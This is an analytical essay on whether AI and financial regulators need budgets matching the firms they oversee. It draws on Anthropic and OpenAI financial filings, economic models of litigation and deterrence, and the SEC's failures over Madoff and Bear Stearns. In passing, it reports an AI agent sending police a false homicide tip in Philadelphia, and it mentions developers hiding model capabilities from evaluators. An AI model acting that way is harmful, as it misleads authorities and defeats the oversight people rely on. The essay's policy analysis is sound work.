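# Does effective technical oversight require regulators to match the resources of the firms they regulate?

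## What resource parity means and how large the gap is

Regulators usually have much less money than the companies they oversee, and the gap is especially large in artificial intelligence (AI). Some people argue that an agency cannot effectively oversee a firm that outspends it many times over. Others argue that the law can make up for a small budget by giving the agency a right to inspect the firm's systems, requiring the firm to publish information, bringing in outside auditors and making the firm pay for the harm it causes.

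In the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department, is the public body that assesses new AI models for safety. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company takes in the equivalent of CAISSI's annual budget about every eighty minutes.

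### Parity in total, parity on a task, and sufficiency

Resource parity means that a regulator has about the same budget, staff and equipment as the firms it oversees. People who call for it may mean parity in total, which compares the regulator's whole budget with everything the firm spends, or parity on a particular task. For example, if a regulator and a developer disagree about whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, parity on that task requires the regulator to spend about as much on the question as the developer does. Sufficiency is a different requirement, which is met when the regulator has enough to do a given job well, whatever the firm spends.

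Let *B* be what the overseer spends on a task, *f* what the firm spends on it, and *c* what it would cost the overseer to do the task well. Parity on the task requires *B* ≥ *f*, and sufficiency requires *B* ≥ *c*. Whether sufficiency requires parity depends on how *c* changes with *f*. An agency's cost of reading a safety report stays much the same whether the firm spent $1 million or $20 million on it. It may even fall if the firm spends more on orderly records, which are easier to check. In a lawsuit, *c* tends to rise with *f* because each side has to answer the other's motions and expert witnesses. If *c* rose dollar for dollar with *f*, sufficiency and parity on the task would be the same thing.

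None of these conditions includes the firm's total spending, yet writers on agency budgets often use it for comparison. In CFA Institute's *Fact File* (2012), Jason Voss called the $1.321 billion budget of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, "paltry". He compared it with a stock market worth about $18.9 trillion and with one bank, Citigroup, which made a profit of $11.1 billion in 2011. Citigroup also raised $1.323 billion that year by selling premises, subsidiaries and repossessed assets, slightly more than the SEC's entire budget. But the SEC does not need to match the scale of Citigroup's asset sales to find out whether the bank's accounts are honest.

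### What the leading developers earn and spend

Anthropic and OpenAI are frontier developers, companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Anthropic's finances are better documented than OpenAI's. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public. The SEC does not vouch for the numbers in the filing, as noted on its cover, but they are the company's own formal statements. OpenAI has put off its share sale until 2027, and much of what the public knows about its finances comes from people who spoke anonymously to reporters.

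In the table below, Anthropic's revenue comes from Khaleej Times, its cash from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge*, and its commitments from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. OpenAI's quarterly revenue comes from one unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*; OpenAI declined to comment. Both firms' operating losses come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The remaining OpenAI figures come from a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times reprinted as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

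| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion (company statement) | $10 billion (unnamed source) |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $567 million (company statement) | $10.9 billion (unnamed source) |
| Annualised revenue | $81 billion at the end of October (company statement) | $50 billion at the end of November (unnamed sources) |
| Commitments to buy or lease, nearly all for computing | $900.9 billion (company statement) | about $750 billion by the end of the decade (press report, no source given) |
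| Funds in hand | $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, June 30 (company statement) | more than $130 billion "on its balance sheet", end of September (company statement) |

The two columns are not fully comparable. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. Part of Anthropic's lead therefore comes from this difference in accounting.

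Anthropic gets most of its computing power through leases and long contracts with suppliers, so this spending appears as operating costs and future commitments. A company that owned its data centres would report much of it as capital spending. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and $5 billion in the third quarter. Of the commitments in the table, $70.7 billion was due within twelve months of September 30.

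Anthropic's net loss is best left out of any comparison with a regulator's budget, because most of it was not spending. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Financial Express explained that about $72.4 billion of this was a non-cash charge, which arose because the company's rising valuation made its convertible notes and similar instruments worth more.

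### The ratio under each claim

The gap is largest when parity means matching a firm's total spending. Anthropic's revenue of $16,286 million and operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 imply operating costs of about $17 billion. CAISSI had $5 million for the same six months, a ratio of about 3,400 to 1. The British institute has eight times CAISSI's money, so its ratio is about 425 to 1. In the third quarter, Anthropic's costs were roughly $17.5 billion for that quarter alone, which puts the American ratio near 7,000 to 1. The reported figures for OpenAI put it at about 8,400 to 1. The ratio for Anthropic doubled within months, although CAISSI's budget had not shrunk and its job had not obviously become twice as hard.

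That $17 billion is a poor denominator because much of it pays for work a regulator doesn't need to do. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that $2.4 billion went on running Claude for paying customers. Partner fees and marketing took about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue, roughly another $3 billion. Serving and selling the product therefore made up about a third of the total, and no regulator needs to copy that work. An evaluator also doesn't have to train a rival to Claude in order to test Claude. A rule tying the public budget to the firm's total costs would also have required raising that budget about fivefold in a year, because Anthropic's operating costs grew by that much between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

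Total wealth still matters because a company with more than $130 billion in hand can quickly move money into whichever dispute threatens it most, while an agency with a fixed appropriation cannot. The total limits what the firm could spend on a dispute, but it is a poor guide to what the firm spends on an ordinary matter.

Measuring parity on a task requires knowing how much Anthropic spends on the same safety tests that CAISSI runs. The company treats its computing power as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. The nearest figure is an estimate by Tom's Hardware that at least $5.93 billion of computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. That is about 1,200 times CAISSI's $5 million, but the ratio almost certainly overstates the gap by a wide margin, since most of this computing has little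 to do with safety tests. If one per cent of it did, a purely illustrative share, Anthropic would have spent $59 million on testing, about twelve times CAISSI's whole budget for the period and one and a half times the British institute's. Depending on which spending is compared, the gap can therefore be thousands to one or small enough for a legislature to close in a single budget.

To judge whether an overseer has enough resources, we need to compare what it has with what its job costs. There is no agreed price for a good evaluation, but the British budget can serve as a rough yardstick. If that budget is about what a competent national evaluator needs, CAISI has an eighth of what it needs. The yardstick is weak because Britain may be choosing to spend too little or too much. Still, a shortfall of eight to one is a different kind of problem from one of 3,400 to 1, and closing the smaller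 gap would cost about $70 million a year.

Effective oversight also requires more than money. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* cited a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the British institute new models before release, then reversed the request. If the developers had complied, the British institute, the better-funded of the two evaluators, would have had no early models to test, whatever its budget.

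### The functions of oversight

Oversight consists of several jobs, and an agency may do one well and another badly on the same budget.

- Writing rules means deciding what firms must and must not do, in terms that an inspector or a court can apply.
- An overseer gathers information either by compelled access, a legal power to obtain a firm's documents, staff, premises or models, or through a disclosure duty, which obliges the firm to produce and report information at its own cost.
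- In an examination, a supervisor inspects a firm's books, systems or conduct without suing it.
- Evaluation is the testing of an AI model to find out what it can do and how it behaves.
- An agency litigates when it asks a court to punish a firm or to make it change its conduct.
- Research supplies the methods for all this work, including tests for abilities that earlier models did not have.
- Emergency response means finding out what went wrong and limiting the damage, for example after an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps without human prompting, sends police a false tip about a homicide, as one recently did in Philadelphia.

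Car safety shows how an evaluator can manage on far less than the industry spends. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets standards. It needs vehicles, a laboratory and people who understand the results, but not a car factory. AI evaluators do not yet have a test as settled as the crash test. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on the evaluation of agents, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act, even on a job as simple as booking a flight. Older methods checked only whether the final booking was correct. An agent can pass that check despite making a serious mistake along the way, so the evaluator has to look at every step. This increases *c* by an amount nobody has yet determined.

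### The case for parity and the case for substitutes

Those who want the gap closed argue that the firm controls the pace. A developer decides when to release a model, how complicated to make it and how hard to contest any finding. An agency with a small fixed budget starts late, runs fewer tests and drops disputes that it cannot afford to finish. Legal powers do not solve this, because the agency still needs people who understand the documents and models it obtains. Voss's article on the SEC is an early, blunt version of this complaint. In AI, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American center more money and support, as La Nación reported, even though the center exists to assess OpenAI's products. Neither Voss nor OpenAI asked for a budget equal to a firm's, so their demands are closer to sufficiency than to parity.

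The case against parity starts from the fact that the firm built the system and holds the records. Ordering it to hand them over costs the public much less than rebuilding the same knowledge from outside. The financial figures above are an example. Anthropic had to disclose its costs because it wanted to sell shares, and it paid for the work of doing so. OpenAI had no such obligation, so the public has to rely on leaks. Auditors and liability also shift costs to the firm, which pays for the checking or for failures.

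Peter Chepucavage, a reader of Voss's article, made this argument about the SEC. He conceded that its current budget was inadequate, but thought it could be adequate if work moved to the securities industry's self-regulatory bodies and those bodies doubled their own budgets. His proposal would shift the cost to the industry rather than eliminate it.

The most prominent advocates of outside checks on AI are Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who have both promoted the work of independent evaluation firms. In September 2026, President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. His administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance.

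Critics of these arrangements object less to the size of the public budget than to the power developers hold. Developers can limit the access of the evaluators they invite in, or invite none. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role remains for government testing if the largest companies set up their own evaluations or hire outsiders. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argued that letting laboratories police their own models weakens independent checks on systems that can do real harm. Competition also limits what firms will volunteer to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the filing to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own initiative, but would take the other steps to slow development only if the whole industry did too.

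## Three ways in which an overseer's budget affects the result

Economists who study conflict and law enforcement have modeled when an overseer's cost of doing a task well, *c*, rises with the firm's spending, *f*. In a contest, such as a lawsuit, the overseer's chance of success depends on its spending relative to the firm's. In deterrence, the overseer has to make breaking the rules unprofitable, and the cost of doing so does not depend on the firm's budget. A threshold task requires a minimum of skill or equipment. Work below that minimum is worthless, and spending far beyond it adds little. The figures below are round numbers that illustrate the models, not estimates for any real agency or firm.

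### Contests

In a contest, each side spends money to raise its own chance of winning, which lowers the other side's chance. A contest success function is a formula that converts the two sides' spending into probabilities. The economist Gordon Tullock devised the best-known one to study rent-seeking, in which firms and lobbies compete for favours from government. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, describe a version for litigation and political campaigns that gives one side an advantage. If the overseer spends *B* on a case and the firm spends *f*, the overseer wins with probability

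*p* = *aB* / (*aB* + *f*).

The number *a* measures the overseer's advantage in evidence or law. If *a* is 1, a dollar buys each side the same influence, and an overseer that spends a tenth of what the firm spends wins about 9% of the time. If *a* is 10, each of the overseer's dollars buys as much influence as ten of the firm's, and the same overseer wins half the time.

| Overseer's spending compared with the firm's | Chance of winning, *a* = 1 | *a* = 10 | *a* = 100 |
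|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| One tenth | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| One hundredth | 1% | 9% | 50% |

Better access to evidence can make up for a smaller budget. An agency that matches the firm's spending but has no other advantage still loses half its cases, and it would have to outspend the firm nine to one to win 90% of them.

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, worked out where such an advantage could come from. In their model, each side pays to gather evidence, and a judge sees the evidence but not what it cost. The judge starts with some belief about the defendant's guilt and revises it according to the relative strength of what the two sides present. The truth matters because evidence for a true claim is usually cheaper to find. If evidence grows in proportion to spending, the advantage is

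*a* = [*π* / (1 − *π*)] × [*φ* / (1 − *φ*)],

where *π* is the judge's initial probability of guilt and *φ*, between 0 and 1, is how far the facts favour the plaintiff. With a neutral judge (*π* = 0.5) and facts that strongly favour the agency (*φ* = 0.9), *a* is 9, and an agency with a tenth of the firm's money wins 47% of the time. A legal right to the firm's internal documents would work in the same direction, since it lowers the agency's cost of proving what happened.

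A demanding standard of proof has the opposite effect. Suppose the judge finds against the firm only if the probability of guilt exceeds some level *γ*, and neither side knows which way the judge leans at the start. Skaperdas and Vaidya's formula for this case multiplies the agency's advantage in evidence by (1 − *γ*)/*γ*, which is 1 at a 50% standard and one ninth at 90%. Moving from the 50% standard to the 90% standard therefore cuts the chance of winning from 50% to 10% for an agency with a tenfold advantage in evidence and a tenth of the firm's money.

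The formula also assumes a particular relation between spending and the chance of winning. A more general version raises each side's spending to a power *m*, which measures how decisive money is. When *a* is 1 and the overseer spends a tenth as much as the firm, its chance of winning is 24% if *m* is one half and only 0.1% if *m* is 3. Spending stops affecting the outcome as *m* approaches zero, while the larger spender always wins as *m* grows without limit. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, similarly concluded that whether lawsuits produce just results depends on how decisive effort is relative to the defendant's true fault.

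There is also a family of models in which the gap in dollars matters instead of the ratio. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*f* − *B*))),

where *k* again measures how decisive spending is. Take *k* as 0.04 and count spending in millions of dollars. An agency with $1 million against a firm's $10 million then has a 41% chance, while one with $10 million against $100 million has less than 3%. Tullock's formula with *a* = 1 gives 9% in both cases, because the ratio is the same. In Hirshleifer's version, each extra dollar buys more than the last until the two sides are equal, after which returns diminish. An agency therefore gains most from additional money just as it draws level with the firm, which makes this the version most favourable to parity. On the other hand, it leaves some chance of success to a side that spends nothing.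 Hirshleifer thought that the difference form suits conflicts in which information is imperfect and the stronger side gets tired or distracted.

### How much a firm will spend on a contest

The calculations so far hold the firm's spending fixed, but a firm can decide how much to spend once it knows what it could lose. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2019), in *Standards of Proof and Civil Litigation*, modelled a lawsuit in which the plaintiff would gain exactly what the defendant would lose. When both sides can choose their spending, they spend the same amount, and the merits and the standard of proof decide the case. In the simplest version, with a case that favours neither side, each spends a quarter of the sum in dispute. The defendant's total wealth has no effect. Finkle (2010), in *Contracts in the Shadow of the Law*, studied a company that sues its own agent for misreporting costs, and likewise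 found that higher awards encourage both parties to spend more.

A plaintiff who spends as much as the defendant can still be likely to lose if the standard of proof is high. In one example from Guerra and colleagues, a plaintiff with a very strong case wins only a quarter of the time because the court requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. By their formula, the same plaintiff would almost certainly win under the ordinary civil standard.

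A public agency can't choose its spending as freely, because the legislature fixes its budget. Suppose that it has $5 million for a case in which the firm could lose a sum *J* of $1 billion. The firm wants to minimise its expected loss plus its legal costs, *pJ* + *f*. Under Tullock's formula, its best choice is

*f* = √(*aBJ*) − *aB*,

which leaves the agency with a chance of √(*aB*/*J*).

With *a* = 1, the firm spends about $66 million and the agency's chance is 7%. With *a* = 10, the firm responds to the stronger threat by spending about $174 million, and the agency's chance rises to 22%. It would have risen to 43% if the firm had still spent $66 million. When the firm has money in reserve, an advantage in evidence therefore still helps the agency, but by less than the table indicates. The firm's spending depends on what it could lose in this case, and its total wealth matters only if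 it is too poor to pay for its best defence.

### Deterrence

Oversight can also work without a contest, if firms expect that breaking the rules will cost them more than it brings in. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to get more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. For a firm that cares only about expected profit, this means that it complies if

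*q* × *d* × *F* ≥ *G*,

where *q* is the share of cases that the overseer inspects, *d* is the probability that an inspection detects a violation, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the firm gains by violating.

Suppose a violation would bring in $100 million, the penalty is $2 billion, and an inspection detects half of all violations. Inspecting 10% of cases is enough to offset the gain, because the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.5 × $2 billion, or $100 million. If there are 200 cases a year and an inspection costs $250,000, the agency needs $5 million for 20 inspections. The calculation is the same for a firm worth $1 billion as for one worth $100 billion, provided the gain and penalty are the same.

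In Becker's model, the cost of catching offenders depends on the available technology and the price of police, judges and equipment, but not on the offender's budget. An agency can therefore deter a firm much richer than itself.

The agency can also trade inspections against penalties. Doubling the penalty to $4 billion would halve the necessary inspection rate to 5%. An agency that inspected every case could deter the same violation with a penalty of $200 million. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe that changing the probability of punishment has more effect than changing its severity. If they are right, an agency that cuts inspections and relies on larger penalties will deter less than the formula predicts.

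Deterrence in this tradition aims to minimise society's total loss rather than to achieve perfect compliance. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains that Becker looked for the amount of crime that minimises this loss, counting both the harm from crime and the cost of fighting it. An agency that leaves some violations unpunished may therefore have the right budget. This standard is reasonable for overcharging customers, but harder to defend when the harm cannot be repaired.

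The formula also assumes that a firm pays once an inspector has found the violation. If the firm can fight the penalty in court, the expected penalty must be multiplied by the agency's chance of winning. An agency that has no legal advantage and spends a tenth as much as the firm has a 9% chance. For that agency, even inspecting every case would not deter the violation, because the expected penalty would be only $91 million, less than the firm's gain. An agency with an even chance of winning can deter the violation by inspecting 20% of cases.

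### Threshold tasks

Some work is useless until the overseer has enough of the right skills or equipment. To test whether an AI model can write working malicious software, for example, an evaluator needs people who can recognise such software and a secure place to run it. Suppose this costs at least $5 million. An agency with $4 million would get no usable answer, while one with $6 million would get a good one. An agency with $50 million might repeat the test more often but would learn little more.

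Matching the developer's spending is irrelevant to such a task. The agency with $6 million can do the test whether the developer spends $1 million or $1 billion on its own version, and an agency that matched a developer's $3 million would still be unable to do it.

Thresholds also affect how an agency should divide its money. If an agency has $10 million and four tasks that cost $5 million each, it can complete two by funding them fully, but none if it splits the money evenly. Raising the budget for one task from $1 million to $4 million would appear to have been a waste, although another $1 million would be enough to complete the task.

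The spending threshold an overseer must pass may depend on how much the firm spends. In another version of Skaperdas and Vaidya's model, both sides know the judge's initial leaning. The plaintiff is then certain to win if its evidence is more than a fixed multiple of the defendant's, and certain to lose otherwise. With a neutral judge and a 90% standard of proof, that multiple is nine. An agency whose spending is ten times as effective as the firm's would need to spend just over nine tenths as much as the firm, which is close to parity. With a 50% standard, it would need to spend just over one tenth as much.

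The minimum can also rise when the developer isn't resisting oversight. If a developer lets its AI agents use more tools, they can go wrong in more ways, so a competent test may need more staff and computing power. The evaluator's budget then has to grow with the complexity of the product, whatever the developer spends on testing.

### Concealment, limited penalties and larger gains

Becker's model leaves out an important use of a firm's money, making violations harder to find. Malik's *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990) models offenders who can pay to lower their chance of being caught and fined. In that model, the highest possible fine is not always the best one, because a larger fine gives offenders more reason to spend on avoidance, and that spending is itself a cost.

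When firms can hide violations, deterrence again depends on how much the overseer spends relative to the firm. Suppose that detection follows Tullock's formula with *a* = 1, so that *d* equals the overseer's spending on an inspection divided by that amount plus the firm's spending on concealment. The overseer inspects 10% of cases at $1 million each, and the penalty is $2 billion. If the firm spends $1 million on concealment, an inspection detects a violation half the time, as before, and the firm gains nothing by violating. If the firm spends $9 million, detection falls to 10% and the expected penalty to $20 million. After the expected penalty and the cost of concealment, the firm keeps $71 million of its $100 million gain.

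If the penalty were quadrupled to $8 billion, the violation would still be profitable, though the most profitable amount for the firm to spend on hiding it would rise from about $13 million to $27 million. Inspecting every case at $1 million each under the original penalty would not be enough either, because the firm could spend about $44 million on hiding the violation and still make about $12 million.

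Concealment makes the firm's spending relevant in this example, but the overseer would not have to match that $44 million. If it inspected every case and spent $1.3 million on each inspection, the firm's best attempt at hiding the violation would cost about $50 million, and the violation would no longer be profitable. The overseer could spend less than 3% of what the firm would have to spend because the firm pays for concealment out of its gain and still risks a $2 billion penalty.

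Duties to keep records and protections for employees who report wrongdoing make it harder for a firm to hide violations. If only the firm understands the system in question, violations may be easy to hide, and an overseer may need both more money and better access.

Limits on penalties weaken deterrence even when the firm hides nothing. The law may cap a fine, and a firm can't pay more than it has. In the original example, with a gain of $100 million and a detection probability of 0.5, a cap of $500 million raises the necessary inspection rate from 10% to 40%. A cap of $200 million raises it to 100%. If the cap is any lower, no amount of inspection is enough, and a larger budget can help only by improving detection.

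The gain from a violation may also grow with the firm. A shortcut that saves a small company $100 million could save $1 billion at a company with ten times the sales. If the penalty stays at $2 billion, the overseer must then inspect every case instead of one in ten. The firm's size matters here, even though its budget still doesn't appear in the formula. If the penalty rises in proportion to the gain, the necessary inspection rate stays the same. A fine set as a percentage of revenue keeps it constant only to the extent that gains rise with revenue.

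### Matching the models to real oversight

These models do not show which of them applies to a given oversight function. An inspection may work by deterrence while the firm cooperates, but become a contest when the firm challenges the inspector's right to see its records. An evaluation may have a fixed minimum cost until the developer has a reason to hide what its model can do.

Data on past cases do not easily settle the question. Jia and colleagues report that the ratio form and its main rivals, including Hirshleifer's difference form, are practically indistinguishable with data, although they have quite different theoretical consequences. Researchers also rarely observe effort itself, so they have to use substitutes such as money or staff numbers. These miss things that may decide the result, such as a particular investigator's skill.

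Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because each side adjusts its effort as the contest goes on. A firm that is losing may hire more lawyers, so high spending can accompany defeat even if each lawyer improved the firm's chances. The choice of cases creates a similar difficulty, since Guerra and colleagues show that the standard of proof changes which disputes reach court. An agency that wins most of its cases on a small budget may have a large legal advantage, or it may have sued only when it was almost sure to win.

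## Examining firms: the SEC, Madoff and the investment banks before 2008

The SEC examined or investigated the money manager Bernard Madoff five times without discovering that he was running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. In the last years of the fraud, another part of the agency supervised five of the largest American investment banks, one of which, Bear Stearns, collapsed in March 2008. The SEC had far less money than Wall Street, but that doesn't prove a lack of money caused either failure. An agency can also fail because its staff do not understand the business, lack the legal power to act, or do not use the power they have.

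### From tip to referral

The SEC may examine a firm on a schedule, for instance after an investment adviser registers, or in response to a tip. SEC staff call an examination prompted by a tip a cause examination. A manager decides whether the tip deserves attention and whom to assign. The team writes a plan listing the violations it will look for and sends the firm a request for documents. Examiners then read the records, interview the firm's staff and compare their answers with the documents.

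Next, examiners verify the firm's records with someone outside the firm. In Madoff's time, they could confirm a stock trade with several outside sources. The Depository Trust Company (DTC) kept records of who held American securities. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, had data on trades. Every trade also has a counterparty, the bank or broker on the other side.

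At the end, the team can close the examination, tell the firm what to correct, or refer the matter to the SEC's Enforcement Division. Enforcement lawyers can take sworn testimony and recommend that the agency sue.

### The complaints about Madoff

In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), the SEC's inspector general counted six substantive complaints that the agency received about Madoff between June 1992 and his confession in December 2008.

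- In 1992, the SEC learned of an unregistered investment company that offered "100%" safe investments with high and very steady returns. The company placed all its customers' money through Madoff.
- One complainant wrote in 2000, 2001 and 2005, with a different version of the same case each time. The 2005 version bore the title "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" and listed about 30 warning signs.
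- In May 2003, a respected hedge fund manager doubted that Madoff traded options in the volume he claimed. Nobody else could reproduce his returns, which had shown no relation to the stock market for more than ten years.
- In April 2004, the SEC found e-mails in which employees of another firm had worked out from public information that Madoff must be misrepresenting his options trading. The exchanges did not trade enough options, and the employees could not imagine who would have taken the other side in private.
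- In October 2005, an anonymous informant who had withdrawn more than $5 million from Madoff described a suspected scheme "on a massive scale".
- In December 2006, a "concerned citizen" alleged that Madoff had mixed a late client's assets, worth well over $10 billion, with money his firm controlled. The same person added in March 2008 that Madoff kept two sets of records.

In 2001, two articles in reputable publications also questioned Madoff's unusually steady returns. The complaints varied in quality and detail, but several raised the question of whether his trades had taken place, which an outsider could answer.

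### What the SEC's staff asked for

In 1992, the SEC suspected the unregistered company of running a Ponzi scheme and made sure its customers got their money back. The staff seem not to have considered that Madoff could have taken that money from other clients. They wanted DTC's records but got them from Madoff instead of from DTC. Kotz saw "an excellent chance" that asking DTC directly would have exposed the fraud that year.

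The hedge fund manager's complaint and the e-mails led to two cause examinations in 2004 and 2005, both after significant delays. Two offices ran them at the same time, each unaware of the other's examination until Madoff told one team that the other already had the information it was seeking. Both teams looked mainly for front-running, or trading ahead of customers' orders, although the complaints suggested that the trades might not exist.

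One team drafted a letter asking NASD for trading data but never sent it because it thought reviewing the data would take too long. In the other examination, an assistant director wrote to a financial institution that Madoff claimed to use to clear his trades. The institution replied that his account had shown no activity in the period in question. The assistant director did not follow up, and the examiners later testified that they had never seen the reply.

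The long 2005 complaint led to an investigation by the Enforcement Division. Its staff focused mostly on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his investors had received adequate disclosures. They asked NASD whether he had held options on a particular date, learned that he had not, and took no further steps. They also drafted a letter to his supposed European counterparties but decided not to send it.

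According to the ABA Journal, Madoff told the inspector general's office that he had thought the investigation meant "game over" for his scheme because the SEC would call DTC on Monday morning. The SEC made him register in 2006, but its investment adviser examiners did not examine him afterwards.

### Why nobody completed the check

The missing check would have been cheap. Based on figures that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins (2025), gave Congress, the agency now spends roughly $500,000 a year per employee. At that rate, having three people work on NASD's data for two months would have cost $250,000. This is only an illustration, but even ten times that amount would have been tiny compared with the fraud, which the ABA Journal put at $65 billion.

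Madoff's wealth did not affect this cost. However much he spent on false account statements, he could not change what DTC and NASD had on file, so the spending could protect him only while the SEC relied on records he supplied.

Staff time is a stronger argument for a larger budget. One team said it did not send the letter because of the time needed to review the data. Kotz also considered recommending that examiners who leave an examination for a more urgent project be required to return and finish it, which suggests that managers were moving a limited staff between projects. But the SEC was also running two nearly identical examinations at once, and better coordination would have freed a whole team without a larger budget.

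Inexperience did more damage. Kotz described both the examination teams and the enforcement staff as relatively inexperienced, and the enforcement staff misunderstood basic features of Madoff's business. His draft recommendations included training staff in how securities trades settle and testing applicants' skills before hiring them. A bigger budget could have helped if the SEC had spent it on training and experienced staff, but hiring more inexperienced examiners would probably have led to more examinations that missed the fraud.

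The SEC had the legal authority it needed. Many private investors, who had no power to compel information, saw the same warning signs and decided that investing with Madoff was unwise. An investor needs much less proof to stay away than the SEC needs to sue, but the SEC did not need that much proof to write to NASD. An SEC review of the examinations found that one team mistakenly feared legal liability if it contacted Madoff's feeder funds, which collected money from investors and passed it to him.

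SEC staff also showed little willingness to pursue the matter. Examiners accepted implausible answers, and the enforcement staff turned down the complainant's offers of more evidence. Kotz found no sign that bribery, personal ties or interference by senior officials explained this.

The SEC's failure to detect Madoff's fraud looks simpler in hindsight than it was. Consultants working for the inspector general repeated parts of the examinations and showed that the right data would have revealed the fraud, but they already knew what to look for. The private investors' doubts are better evidence that the staff could have recognised the problem, because they came before Madoff confessed.

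The unfinished examinations also did harm. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and the agency's failure to find fraud encouraged more people to invest. Verification required a minimum amount of work to be useful, and doing less was worse than doing nothing, because outsiders could not tell an incomplete examination from a complete one.

### Supervising the five investment banks

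The SEC created the Consolidated Supervised Entity programme in 2004 for large broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. A broker-dealer in the programme could use mathematical models instead of the standard ratios to calculate its required capital, the excess of assets over liabilities that absorbs losses. In return, its parent company accepted SEC supervision of the whole group. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) attributes the firms' decision to join to the favourable capital treatment and to the restrictions the European Union would otherwise have placed on their business there. The SEC directly supervised Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

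About 25 people ran the programme. Some 13 of them monitored the firms, with a team of three on each, and relied mainly on meetings, informal conversations and the firms' own filings. Seven others carried out inspections, and by September 2008 their office had no head. In March 2007 Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, had decided to move the inspections to the Division of Trading and Markets, which ran the programme. Eighteen months later, the division had not completed any inspections. The SEC had also approved four of the five firms for the programme before it finished inspecting them.

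Despite their small numbers, the monitors found many of Bear Stearns's weaknesses. They knew that its holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for years and had exceeded its internal limits, and that it had borrowed heavily. Its assets were about 33 times its shareholders' equity, so a fall of roughly 3% in their value would have wiped out the equity. The monitors also knew that the firm's risk managers at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities, worked too close to the traders and were persistently short of staff. But the division did not try to limit the mortgage holdings or make the firm borrow less.

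The shortage of risk managers at Bear Stearns is a problem for the idea that a regulator should match a firm's resources on a particular task. A wealthy firm may spend very little on that task. The SEC could have matched Bear Stearns's spending on mortgage risk control and still have had too few people.

#### Rules that Bear Stearns obeyed

Bear Stearns met the programme's capital and liquidity standards throughout the week it collapsed. The programme required the firm to hold $5 billion in liquidity (cash and assets it could quickly turn into cash), and it had $21 billion in early March 2008. It ran short within days because lenders refused to lend to it even against good collateral. The SEC's stress test had assumed that such loans would remain available and that a crisis would last a year. Bear Stearns had already developed a more realistic test than the SEC's, a 60-day analysis that did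 not assume unlimited secured lending.

More inspectors applying the SEC's test would have confirmed that Bear Stearns passed it. The agency needed a better standard, which depends on expertise and rule-writing. Even a much richer agency might have missed the problem. The banks had far more money for modelling than the SEC did, but Cox wrote in his reply to the inspector general that risk models used throughout American banking left out a total collapse of the mortgage market.

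The Division of Trading and Markets rejected much of the inspector general's criticism. It complained that his outside expert had spent only three hours with its staff and that his office had not interviewed its senior managers. It also argued that the failure of IndyMac, a bank, and the rescue of AIG, an insurer, raised questions about the supervision of all kinds of financial firms. The inspector general's audit shows that supervisors identified serious risks and did little about them. He did not claim that weak supervision had caused the collapse of Bear Stearns, so the audit cannot show that stronger supervision would have prevented it.

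Critics also blamed the 2004 programme for removing a limit on borrowing. The audit noted that brokers previously had to keep debt below 15 times their net capital or meet an alternative test based on customer accounts. The division replied that the five firms' brokers were already using the alternative test before 2004, so the programme had not freed them from an explicit limit.

#### Money, authority and the will to act

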